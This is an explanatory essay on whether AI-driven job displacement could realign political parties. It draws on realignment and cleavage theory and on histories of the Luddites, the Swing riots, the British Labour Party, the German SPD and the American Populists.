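# AI Job Displacement and Party Realignment: Could Lost Work Redraw Left and Right?

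## What is a party realignment, and how could job loss cause one?

A party realignment is a lasting change in which social groups support which parties. It differs from a swing, in which voters turn against a government at one election and return at the next. In 2026 several commentators argued that AI would cause the next realignment. Their basic argument is that AI will put people out of work, that those people will turn to whichever party promises to do something about it, and that the parties will end up with different voters than they have today.

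Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, and his team rated 784 occupations and counted 9.3 million American jobs vulnerable to AI, as Jake Angelo reported in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (2026). Chakravorti's "Wired Belt" includes the suburbs of big cities such as Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit, all in states that either party can win. In the Financial Times' *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, he predicts a "drastic political realignment" led by white-collar workers (those in office, professional or administrative jobs). He told Angelo that moving 100,000 voters in the swing states could change the result of an election. It could, since Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 29,000 votes. But a shift of that size can change who wins an election without any social group switching parties for good.

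Other forecasters expect a realignment but disagree about who gains. In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, the Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2026) thinks anger at AI will split the mainstream parties and bring left-wing and right-wing populists together. *最先拥抱AI的民主党，为何被AI反噬？* (2026), a Chinese journal article republished under that title by the news site 凤凰网, predicts that AI will bring the United States into a new political cycle led by conservatives. It argues that Republicans are courting both workers and technologists while Democrats are losing touch with them.

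Two things explain the timing. More Americans fear losing their job to technology: 40% in a poll Wooldridge cites, up from 28% two years earlier. The parties have also looked less cohesive than usual. On the day of the November 2026 midterms, the Hindustan Times' *What the Midterms Campaign Tells Us About Where Our Politics Are Headed* (2026) described their fracturing as a historic opportunity for a realignment.

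Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, calls the usual story "directionally right, but vague". Some of the vagueness is in the job numbers. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or assist with. Displacement is work actually lost to it, through layoffs or hiring that never happens. A bookkeeper whose software now drafts half her invoices is exposed, but she may end up better paid because she can handle more clients. If her firm lets her go, AI has displaced her. If the firm also decides not to take on a trainee next year, AI has displaced the trainee too, probably without the trainee knowing.

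The 9.3 million figure counts jobs that AI could take, so it can be right even though unemployment among young workers, which Angelo cites alongside it, had fallen to 7.6% from 9.2% the previous September. The same care applies to maps such as Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure*, which relates where exposed workers live to how they vote. It shows where people might lose from AI, but some of those people will gain.

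### Left and right on two axes

"Left" and "right" each have an economic and a cultural meaning. Economically, the left favours redistribution and the right favours free markets. Culturally, the left is socially liberal and the right is socially conservative. Many people are left on one and right on the other, and which party they vote for depends on whether the parties are divided over economics or culture.

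In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders borrows a chart from Jennifer Victor and Scott McClurg. Economics runs from left to right, culture runs from top to bottom, and a line separates the two American party coalitions. In 1960 the line was nearly vertical because economics divided the parties, and a social conservative who sided with labour could comfortably vote Democratic. By 2024 it was almost horizontal, with educated cosmopolitans on one side and populists on the other. Voters without a college degree backed Trump over Kamala Harris that year by 56% to 42%. Saunders warns that the angles are illustrative and that nobody has estimated them.

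A little arithmetic shows how the line can turn while voters stand still. Score a voter's economic views *e* from −1 (redistribution) to +1 (free markets) and her cultural views *c* from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Let *w* be the weight she puts on economics, between 0 and 1. She votes for the right when

*w·e* + (1 − *w*)·*c* > 0.

Suppose a factory worker has *e* = −0.6 and *c* = +0.4. If economics carries nine-tenths of the weight, her total is −0.54 + 0.04 = −0.50, and she votes left. If it carries one-tenth, her total is −0.06 + 0.36 = +0.30, and she votes right. She switches from left to right when *w*, the weight on economics, falls below 0.4, even though her views haven't changed.

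The weight *w* is what political scientists call salience, or how much an issue counts in people's political choices, as distinct from what they think about it. A commuter who is furious about the potholes on her road may still vote only on taxes, in which case potholes have no salience for her. AI may likewise worry voters without much affecting how they vote. Wooldridge cites a poll in which 66% of American voters were fearful of AI, yet Saunders notes that it ranks well below inflation, immigration, healthcare, abortion and crime in Pew's polling on voters' priorities.

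Scholars disagree about whether party leaders or voters do more to change what divides the parties. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz give voters a larger role. They argue that people already held fairly consistent views and sorted themselves once the parties were distinct enough to choose between. If Carmines and Stimson are right, AI will divide voters in whatever way party leaders decide. On Saunders and Abramowitz's account, the leaders' present positions matter less than what voters already believe about technology, regulation and lost work.

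### Sharp, slow and cyclical realignments

The American political scientist V. O. Key introduced the idea of a critical election in *A Theory of Critical Elections* (1955), defining it as an election with a realignment "both sharp and durable". His main case was New England in 1928, when the Democrats nominated Al Smith, who drew in low-income, Catholic, urban voters from recent immigrant families. Key compared Somerville, a largely Catholic city of 104,000 next to Boston, with Ashfield, a Protestant farming town of 860. Between 1920 and 1928 the Democratic share rose steeply in Somerville and fell in Ashfield, and the gap was still there in 1952. The pattern held across Massachusetts, where the average Democratic share rose from 29.5% to 55.7% in towns of 50,000 people or more, Key's largest size group, but only from 16.5% to 18.6% in towns with fewer than 1,000.

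Key then looked at the 25 New Hampshire towns that moved most towards the Democrats in 1932, at the bottom of the Depression. Their Democratic vote rose sharply, then fairly quickly fell back to its old position relative to other towns. Key guessed that hard times had driven lifelong Republicans to vote for a change, after which they "gradually found their way back to the party of their fathers". He could not confirm this because he had only town totals, not records of individual voters. He also suspected that in much of New England the Depression would have produced the 1928 division by itself if Smith's candidacy had not already done so. Mass unemployment can therefore move many votes with or without causing a lasting realignment.

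Some realignments are gradual. In 1959 Key added the idea of secular realignment. The encyclopedia entry *Political Realignment* quotes his definition of it as "a movement of the members of a population category from party to party" over several presidential elections. The line in Saunders's chart took six decades to turn, which fits this definition better than that of a sharp realignment.

In 1970, Walter Dean Burnham went further and argued that realignments occur roughly every three decades. Merrill, Grofman and Brunell (2008) point out that it is unclear what repeats in this cycle, since in Burnham's examples the party that ends up dominant is sometimes a new one and sometimes the same one as before. David Mayhew criticized the theory more fully in *Electoral Realignments* (2002). He checked fifteen claims from the literature against the record and concluded that American elections, parties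 and policymaking had never followed a regular cycle of realignments. He doubted that 1896 deserved its reputation as a realigning election and found no certifiable realignment after 1932.

James Campbell (2006), in *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, tested for realignments using regressions on the national presidential vote and on seats in the House of Representatives. He found lasting shifts beginning in 1894–96 and 1930–32, and a staggered one that reached presidential voting in 1968 and Congress only in 1994. The average Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by about four points after 1896, but that drop is statistically significant only if Campbell leaves out 1912, when Theodore Roosevelt split the Republican vote. The shift in House seats is significant with every election included. Campbell also found an extra realignment in 1874–76, which no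 proposed schedule of realignments had predicted. The gaps between his dates are about twenty, thirty-six and thirty-six years, which is a poor fit for the supposed thirty-year rhythm. Realignments probably do happen, but there is very little evidence that one is due.

Campbell's test could miss a realignment caused by AI because it measures the national balance between the parties, and he deliberately sets aside movements that cancel out. If equal numbers of office workers and manual workers switched parties in opposite directions, both parties would have new voters, but his regressions would show no change.

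### Cleavages, and why parties outlive them

European scholars studied the same question through cleavages, which are durable social divisions whose members share an identity and are organised by parties, unions or churches. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, traced western Europe's parties to four cleavages. Two arose from the building of nation-states and two from the Industrial Revolution. Vincenzo Emanuele and Bruno Marino (2025), in *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*, counted the parties that grew from each cleavage over 353 election periods in 17 countries.

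| Conflict | Origin | Parties on the losing side | Countries with such parties (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre against periphery | Nation-building | Regional and ethnic | 9 |
| State against church | Nation-building | Christian democratic and religious | 14 |
| Countryside against city | Industrialisation | Agrarian | 13 |
| Workers against owners | Industrialisation | Socialist, communist and labour | 17 |

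Only the conflict between workers and owners produced parties everywhere, and the rise of those labour parties is the obvious precedent for claims about AI. The conflict between countryside and city, however, suggests that economic grievances alone may not be enough to create a party. Farmers had such grievances across Europe, but Lipset and Rokkan observed that separate agrarian parties appeared only where a cultural divide between country and city had made the dispute over prices more bitter. Elsewhere, existing parties and interest groups absorbed the dispute.

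They wrote that cleavages do not become party conflicts "as a matter of course". A new movement has to cross four thresholds. The authorities must accept protest as legitimate. The movement's supporters must have the vote. It must win seats, alone or inside an older party. And a majority, once won, must be enough to change things. White-collar workers in today's democracies crossed the first two long ago. Winning seats is harder, particularly under the simple-majority voting used in Britain and the United States, which sets a high barrier against new parties. In the United States, a movement of displaced workers would almost certainly have to work through the Democrats or the Republicans.

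Lipset and Rokkan's most quoted claim is that party systems had "frozen": with a few exceptions, those of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, and most voters were younger than the parties they voted for. Johan Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, concluded that the claim was too loosely framed to test. Emanuele and Marino tested a version of it anyway, scoring each cleavage by how many votes its parties won and how rarely voters switched to parties on the other side. They found that the class cleavage kept strengthening, by almost 13 points between the 1920s and the 1960s, while the others looked stable overall but moved in opposite directions in different countries. "Frozen" is therefore too strong a word, but the parties of the industrial age did survive two world wars and great social change, and anyone who expects AI to displace them has to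 account for that survival.

### Six links from lost work to a new alignment

For displacement to cause a realignment, six things must happen: a technology must remove work; identifiable groups must lose by it; they must blame someone; they must organise; a party must take up their cause; and the new loyalty must last. Even if each step is plausible, all six together are less likely than any one alone. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). At 90% each, the figure is still only 53%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, and some steps may not be necessary. Chakravorti thinks the threat of job loss alone could be enough to prompt people to act.

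1. **A technology removes work.** It may lower wages instead. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles argues that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, while employers use it to strip the skill out of work and hold down pay. That is a grievance too, but a different one, and the parties of the left already have a language for it.

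2. **Identifiable groups lose.** Losses may scatter across many occupations and towns, or fall on applicants whom no firm ever hires, and such people have little reason to see one another as a group. Emanuele and Marino found that the class cleavage was stronger where the industrial working class was larger and more homogeneous.

3. **They blame someone.** The blame may land a long way from the technology. A writer in UnHerd argues that blue-collar anger over earlier automation mostly turned into cultural resentment. Wooldridge thinks AI's executives are easier targets, because they warn of the harm and go ahead anyway.

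4. **They organise.** Losing a job also takes away the workplace where people organise, and Paolo Natali, in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026), expects displacement to make unions harder to build. Chakravorti is more hopeful about office workers, who write well and "know their congressman's phone number", though a lot of separate phone calls do not make a movement.

5. **A party takes up their cause.** If both parties do, voters have no reason to switch. John Geer (1991), in *Critical Realignments and the Public Opinion Poll*, reasoned that parties with good polling will avoid taking opposite sides on any issue the public cares about deeply, so that critical realignments may be a thing of the past. The polarisation of the decades since makes that look doubtful as a general rule. The economist Arnold Kling has a different objection, which Saunders reports in *AIPolitics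 19* and largely accepts: AI matters mainly to college-educated Democrats, and it will become one more plank in a coalition that already exists.

6. **The new loyalty lasts.** Voters may go home, as New Hampshire's did after 1932. The Democrats won the November 2026 midterms by a landslide, but AEI's *How Landslides Renew American Politics* (2026) notes that the public still has a very low opinion of them. Bennett Carpenter (2026), in *A Decisive Repudiation. But is it Realignment?*, writing from the left and delighted by the result, also thinks it will open a new era only if the majority hardens into a lasting coalition. Key could settle the matter for Somerville because he had six later presidential elections to look at.

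## How did industrialisation produce labour parties in Europe?

The Luddites first attacked textile machines in Britain in 1811, but the Labour Party did not overtake the Liberals until the 1922 election. Most workers who lost their livelihoods to machines early in that period died long before they could have voted for a Labour candidate. Although Germany industrialised later than Britain, its workers had a national party by 1875, which the government tried to destroy.

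### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in organised raids and signed threatening letters with the name of a legendary weaver, Ned Ludd. The raids began around Nottingham and reached Yorkshire and the North West before they died out in 1816. The Luddites objected to low pay, child labour and poor-quality goods as much as to machinery. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged seventeen men the following January.

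Earlier machines had caused less lasting unrest. Workers rioted against spinning machinery in 1779 but then gave up. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) explain that they gave up because cheap machine-spun yarn still had to be woven, so displaced spinners could find work in weaving. The number of handloom weavers in Britain grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

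In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2016) argues that hand-loom weavers' high earnings in their good years made it worth developing a machine to replace them, even a bad one. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, passed its thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It was profitable only because factories could run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and employ women at lower wages.

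A handloom weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 120. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the power loom, but the timing only partly supports this. In 1820 there were about 14,000 power looms, and the number of hand weavers was still growing. The trade was easy to learn and needed little money to enter, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall. Power looms then made recovery impossible as their number rose to at least 100,000 by 1833.

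Weavers had little power to resist. The law prevented them from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. When their petitions to Parliament about wages failed, weavers increasingly demanded parliamentary reform. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people met in Manchester to support reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force, which became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

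### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

For farm labourers, the threat was the threshing machine. Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much. Between 1830 and 1832, rioters acting in the name of a fictitious "Captain Swing" carried out more than 3,000 attacks across 45 counties, burning property and smashing threshing machines.

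Historians also blame the harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France for these riots. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched nearly 119,000 newspaper issues for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added machines recorded in farming surveys, and matched all these machines to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

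That comparison doesn't establish cause. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some third factor may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and it was hard to grow on heavy British clay, so soil affected where machines were used for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, when machines were rarer, soil did not predict unrest.

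This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, although a poor wheat harvest could have hurt the same parishes directly. The size of the effect is less certain. The soil-based estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per machine must be too high, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then have caused more than the total of about 3,000 riots. The likely reason is that most machines never appeared in print. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had an advertisement mentioning one. If the records include roughly one machine in nine, the effect is nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large when the average parish had 0.3 riots.

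Labourers rioted less where they could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. Enclosure, which took away common land where labourers had kept animals, seems to have made the unrest worse. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, because the soil method works poorly on the smaller samples.

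The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. Parliament passed the first Reform Act in 1832, partly because it feared further disorder. The new voters were mostly middle-class men, and the labourers who had rioted still had no vote.

### Engels' pause

Workers in general, not just weavers and threshers, gained little from the early Industrial Revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what pay would buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, about when that period was ending.

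Allen argues that new technology made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profit, but for decades the economy had less capital than the new technology required, so most of the gains went to the owners of capital. Once investment caught up, wages grew with output.

Other economic historians dispute the wage figures. Gregory Clark's series shows real wages rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's shows a 35% rise. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, point out that estimates based on day wages require a guess at how many days people worked, so they used the pay of workers hired by the year instead. Allen replies that parts of Clark's price index are worse than the index it replaced, and that even Clark's figures show a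 pause.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer either rival wage series, but he disagrees with Allen about who gained. He first corrects the arithmetic: Allen's method should give growth in output per worker of 39%, not 46%. His larger objection concerns labour's share of national income, which is

labour's share = (*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*),

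where *w* is the money wage, *p* the price of everything the country produces, *Y* real output and *L* the number of workers. Allen had to use the cost of living for *p*, because no good series of output prices existed at the time. The two diverged. The price of cotton cloth fell quickly, so a mill owner could be paying more for labour, measured in cloth, while his workers could buy hardly any more bread. With output prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Allen had it falling to 44.4%. Profits did take a larger share of income, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

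Crafts's correction matters for anyone who cites the period as proof that machines shift income from workers to owners. It matters less for explaining the politics, because workers knew what their wages would buy but not labour's share of national income. Crafts's own figures, which use Allen's wages, show living standards rising by under 12% in the fifty years to 1820.

The pause in wage growth also ended sixty years before the Labour Party began. Stagnant pay led to riots, petitions and a mass campaign for the vote, but the party was formed after two generations of rising pay for most workers.

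### From the Charter to the Labour Party

Chartism was the mass campaign, and its People's Charter of 1838 demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament and an end to the rule that they must own property. Handloom weavers were among its keenest supporters. More than three million people signed the petition of 1842, but the House of Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners. The movement faded after a final petition failed in 1848, although by 1918 Parliament had conceded all its demands except annual elections.

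The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, and the 1884 Act extended it to the countryside and the mining villages, so that about 60% of men could vote. Most working-class voters supported one of the existing parties. The first two working men in Parliament, elected in 1874, were miners' leaders who sat with the Liberals.

Unions grew alongside the electorate. Parliament legalised them in 1824, and they formed a national body, the Trades Union Congress, in 1868. For a long time their members were mainly skilled men, but after the London dock strike of 1889 they recruited many more unskilled workers, and by 1900 they had about two million members. In 1899 the railwaymen's union persuaded the Congress to call a conference on getting more working men into Parliament. The vote was close, 546,000 to 434,000, with the miners and cotton workers mostly against. The conference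 met in February 1900 and set up the Labour Representation Committee.

Several small socialist groups also joined Britain's Labour Representation Committee, but the political scientist Stefano Bartolini concludes in *Electoral, Partisan, and Corporate Socialism* (1996) that the Trades Union Congress's support "actually created the party". That support was half-hearted at first, and the Committee won two seats in the 1900 election.

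A court ruling then strengthened union support for the Committee. Railwaymen had struck against the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales, and in 1901 the House of Lords ruled that the company could sue their union for its losses. The union paid £23,000 in damages and nearly as much again in legal costs. Any strike could now bankrupt a union, and only Parliament could change the law. Membership of the unions affiliated to the Committee more than doubled within two years.

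In 1903 the Committee and the Liberals secretly agreed not to compete in certain seats. The Committee won 29 seats in 1906, most of them where no Liberal stood, and renamed itself the Labour Party. The new Liberal government reversed the Taff Vale ruling that year. It later introduced old-age pensions and, in 1911, the first national unemployment insurance. The Liberals were trying to absorb working-class demands, as established parties had absorbed farmers' grievances in much of Europe, and until 1914 they seemed fairly successful. Labour had 42 seats after the election of December 1910 and still depended on Liberal goodwill.

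The First World War ended that arrangement. In 1916 the Liberals split between H. H. Asquith and David Lloyd George, who replaced him as prime minister with Conservative support. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30, nearly tripling the electorate. Labour adopted a socialist constitution, opened itself to individual members and ran more than 350 candidates in that year's election, compared with 56 in December 1910. It won about a fifth of the vote but only 57 seats. In 1922 it won 142 seats, more than the two Liberal factions combined.

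Historians still disagree about whether the wider franchise or the Liberal split did more to help Labour. Both changes and the jump in candidates came within two years, so historians can't separate their effects using the election results alone.

### Did displaced workers build the party?

Workers displaced by machines mostly did not build Britain's Labour Party. Only a few thousand handloom weavers were left by the 1860s, decades before the party's founding conference in 1900. The unions that built the party belonged to industries that were hiring. Coal mining employed fewer than half a million people in 1880 and more than 1.1 million in 1913, when machines still cut less than a tenth of British coal. The 1899 motion and the Taff Vale case both came from the railways, which hardly existed when the weavers' wages collapsed.

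These workers could also stop other people's work, because a strike by miners or railwaymen soon affected factories and homes across the country. Farm labourers found it much harder to organise, and the southern counties where Swing had been strongest did not become Labour strongholds. Norfolk was an exception, as its farmworkers' union helped to elect Labour members in the 1920s. But these farmworkers were organised and employed, and the Swing riots had happened ninety years earlier.

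The miners complicate this account. They had more bargaining power than any other workers, but their federation didn't join Labour until 1909, because many of their leaders already sat in Parliament as Liberals. Growth and the ability to strike therefore explain which workers could build a party better than they explain when workers wanted one.

The second complication is that some of the workers who built the Labour Party did worry about machines. Shoemakers fought their employers over new machinery in 1895, and in 1897–98 employers locked out the engineers in a dispute partly about who would run the new machine tools. Both unions later supported Labour. Their members feared displacement, but they still had jobs, wages to pay union dues, and workmates to organise with.

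In 1902 David Shackleton, an official of a Lancashire weavers' union, became Labour's third member of Parliament. His union's members, many of them women who couldn't vote for him, ran power looms, sometimes in the same towns where those machines had ruined the handloom weavers.

Displaced weavers had earlier helped to turn complaints about wages into a demand for the vote, without which no labour party could have won seats, but they did not live to vote for one. If the same pattern held for AI, the people to watch would include workers whom employers still can't easily do without, as well as those who have lost their jobs.

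### Germany's party before its power

All German men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament, from its foundation in 1871. The party later known as the SPD, or Social Democrats, formed four years later, when a workers' association that Ferdinand Lassalle had started in 1863 merged with a rival. Unions created the party in Britain, but Bartolini shows that socialist organisers in Germany helped to create the unions, partly to find recruits.

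The early German party is also a partial exception to the point about expanding industries. Many of its first supporters were craftsmen under pressure from factories, and its leader August Bebel was a wood-turner. Most still had a trade to practise, so they were closer to the threatened British engineers than to the ruined weavers.

Chancellor Otto von Bismarck used force and concessions against Germany's socialist party. The Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 banned its organisations, meetings and newspapers, though socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals. He then introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. The programme did not cover job loss, and Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927.

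The German socialists won 9% of the vote in 1877, almost 20% in 1890, the year the Anti-Socialist Law lapsed, and 35% in 1912, when they became the largest party in the Reichstag. Bismarck failed to stop their rise, but these totals don't rule out that his social insurance slowed it. The industrial workforce was growing quickly, and the socialist vote might have grown even faster without the insurance.

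Bartolini argues that Bismarck's anti-socialist law restricted the unions so severely that it pushed them towards the party for protection, which Bismarck can't have wanted. In Austria a harsher campaign nearly wiped out the socialist party, and afterwards the party and unions were probably closer than anywhere else in continental Europe. The British authorities had more success against the Luddites and Swing rioters, who had neither votes nor lasting organisations.

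### Why the left was stronger in some countries

Industrialisation only partly explains the strength of labour parties, since the countries with the most industry often did not have the strongest ones. Switzerland industrialised earlier than Sweden, but in the early 1920s the Swiss socialists won about 23% of the vote and the Swedish Social Democrats about 36%.

Bartolini's comparison of thirteen countries suggests that how easily workers could organise together affected how labour parties developed. Swiss socialists had to organise across several languages and across cantons with their own party systems. Belgium also industrialised early, but its movement was divided between Flemish cooperatives and French-speaking anarchists. France's socialists formed at least five rival organisations before uniting in 1905, and its unions insisted on staying independent of all of them. The Scandinavian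 countries had fewer religious and linguistic divisions, and their parties and unions shared leaders and members from the start. For more than a decade, the Norwegian party's executive also served as the national union headquarters.

Bartolini measured these differences in his later book, *The Political Mobilization of the European Left, 1860-1980*. According to Emanuele's summary in *Lost in Translation?*, the left did better where the industrial working class was strong and where more people belonged to unions and left-wing parties. Bartolini counted a working class as strong if it was large and homogeneous, meaning that most wage-earners worked in industry rather than on farms or in services.

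Membership figures need careful interpretation, because a successful party can recruit people into unions, just as unions can recruit people into a party. A party could even succeed without strong unions. In 1914, Finland's socialist party had about 70,000 members and massive electoral support, while the country's unions had only about 30,000 members.

Emanuele repeated the analysis for nineteen countries between 1946 and 2018 and found that the size and make-up of the working class still predicted the left's vote. Union and party membership had also mattered, but it made no significant difference in the last twenty-five years of the period. The old route from workplace to union to party may therefore be a poor guide to how a new group of workers would enter politics now.

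### How long it took, and what made it quicker

The union and party dates below are Bartolini's.

| Stage | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Most men can vote in national elections | 1884 | 1871 |
| National union organisation | 1868 | 1875 |
| National workers' party | 1900 | 1875 |
| About a fifth of the vote | 1918 | 1890 |
| Largest party in parliament | 1929 | 1912 |
| First leads a government | 1924 | 1918 |

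Once founded, the German and British parties grew at a similar pace. The German party took fifteen years to win a fifth of the vote, and the British party took eighteen. The German party reached that share earlier mostly because it was founded earlier. Even so, it led a government only after the monarchy fell, because until then the emperor chose the chancellor regardless of the Reichstag's composition.

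Workers needed the vote to win seats, but it didn't guarantee them a strong party. French men had it from 1848, long before France had a united socialist party. Bartolini suggests that an early franchise can even make mass organisation harder, because politicians build local followings before workers have organisations of their own. Labour faced a related problem in Britain, where many workers were already loyal Liberals or Conservatives by the time the party appeared.

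Electoral rules affected how new parties grew and whether old ones survived. Germany used single-member districts with runoffs, which let other parties combine against the socialists, and it never redrew the districts as the cities grew. In 1907 the SPD won 29% of the vote but only 43 of 397 seats. Britain's rules at first forced Labour to bargain with the Liberals, but later hurt the Liberals. The Commons rejected proportional representation during the reforms of 1918, and in October 1924 the Liberals won nearly 18% of the vote but only 40 of 615 seats. Belgium had adopted proportional representation in 1899, when its Liberals were similarly squeezed between Catholics and socialists, and they remained a governing party.

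## Why did industrialisation realign American parties differently?

By the 1850s almost every white man in the United States could vote, about thirty years before most British men could. The main parties had already recruited most of these voters by the time heavy industry arrived, and no labour party ever displaced either one. Industrial change still moved large numbers of American voters in the 1890s and again in the 1930s, but mostly between Democrats and Republicans. In the early 1960s, politicians and the press openly worried about machines taking jobs, but hardly anyone switched parties over it.

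### The farmers' party

The first of these upheavals began on farms, and job displacement played little part in it. Railroads and new machinery opened up huge areas of farmland in the United States and abroad, and crop prices fell. Wheat dropped from about a dollar a bushel in the early 1880s to about fifty cents in 1894. Farmers still had plenty of work but earned less for it.

Debt made falling prices much harder on farmers. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat was a dollar a bushel owed the equivalent of 1,000 bushels. If the price fell to fifty cents, he owed 2,000 bushels, before interest. Farmers also had to pay a railroad to carry their crops to market, and often only one line was available.

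In the 1880s many farmers joined the Farmers' Alliance, which organised cooperatives, and in July 1892 the movement founded the People's Party, or Populists, at a convention in Omaha. In their platform, reprinted in History Matters' *The Omaha Platform*, the delegates blamed falling prices on a shortage of money. They wanted the government to coin unlimited silver, valuing sixteen ounces of it at one ounce of gold. Because silver was worth much less than that on the open market, its owners would have had it made into coins, and the extra money would have raised prices. They also demanded a graduated income tax, public ownership of the railroads and cheap government loans.

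The party's presidential candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5% of the vote that November and carried Kansas, Colorado, Idaho and Nevada. He did best in Nevada, a silver-mining state, with 67%. He won very few votes in the industrial Northeast.

A financial panic in 1893 then led to a severe depression, with peak unemployment estimated at about 12% to 18%. President Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, supported the gold standard. In 1896 his party repudiated him by nominating William Jennings Bryan, a 36-year-old former congressman from Nebraska who campaigned for silver. The Populists had to decide whether to split the silver vote or support a Democrat. They endorsed Bryan but nominated their own running mate, and most of their voters never returned to the Populist Party.

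### Why many factory workers voted for McKinley

Rural and urban workers had conflicting interests on prices, although the Omaha delegates had declared that the two groups' interests were the same and that "their enemies are identical". A farmer with a mortgage needed higher wheat prices. A factory worker who still had a job and rented his home gained from cheap bread, and his wages might not keep up if silver pushed prices higher.

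The Republican candidate, William McKinley, offered workers the gold standard and high tariffs. The tariffs protected factory jobs from foreign competition, but for farmers, who sold their crops at world prices, they mainly raised the cost of manufactured goods. McKinley could also blame the depression on the Democrats. Some employers told their workers that the factory would close if Bryan won, so some votes for McKinley reflected fear of losing a job rather than support for the gold standard.

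McKinley won by 51.0% to 46.7% and carried every state in the Northeast, including Connecticut with 63% and Rhode Island with 68%. State totals can't show how factory workers voted, but it would have been very difficult to win such industrial states by margins that large without many of their votes.

The evidence on farmers is more direct. Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues (2019), in *Populists at the Polls*, found that Bryan did well where crop prices had fallen, interest rates were high and railroads were scarce. Farmers with few lines nearby may have paid the most to ship their crops, which could reconcile the railroad result with the Populists' hatred of the railroad companies. Eichengreen and colleagues also estimated that a large further fall in crop prices or rise in interest rates could have won Bryan the election. Economic distress clearly moved votes, but there wasn't enough of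 it in the states Bryan needed.

In the South, race also limited the Populists. Where they cooperated with Black voters and Republicans, as in North Carolina, Democrats responded with fraud and violence. Southern states then used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from nearly all Black men and many poor white men, which removed much of the potential support for any later party of the rural poor.

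Several of the Populists' proposals outlived the party.

| Demand in 1892 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Graduated income tax | Constitutional amendment, 1913. Congress proposed it under a Republican president, and Democrats passed the tax itself |
| Direct election of senators | Constitutional amendment, 1913 |
| Postal savings banks | Created under a Republican president, 1910 |
| Shorter working hours | Democrats legislated an eight-hour day for railroad workers in 1916 and a forty-hour week for many others in 1938 |
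| Public ownership of railroads | Federal control from 1917 to 1920 only |
| Unlimited silver coinage | Never adopted |

Both main parties took up the demands that appealed to voters outside the farm states. The demand for silver coinage, which had defined the 1896 campaign, failed. The Populists therefore considerably influenced policy but had very little success as an organisation.

### What the Depression changed

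American politicians worried about machines replacing workers before the Depression too. The think tank ITIF (2018) quotes James Davis, the Republican labor secretary, asking in 1927 whether machinery would leave the country with "chronic and increasing unemployment". If voters shared his concern, it didn't stop his party from winning 40 of the 48 states in the 1928 presidential election.

The Depression also hurt people whose jobs were not at risk from machines. By 1933 about a quarter of the workforce had no job, and farmers were losing their land as prices collapsed again. Mechanisation had usually displaced workers in one trade or town at a time, often with no obvious person to blame. In the Depression, miners, shop assistants and wheat farmers all lost income under the same president, and they could vote against him in the same election. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, won 57% of the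 vote in 1932 and 61% in 1936.

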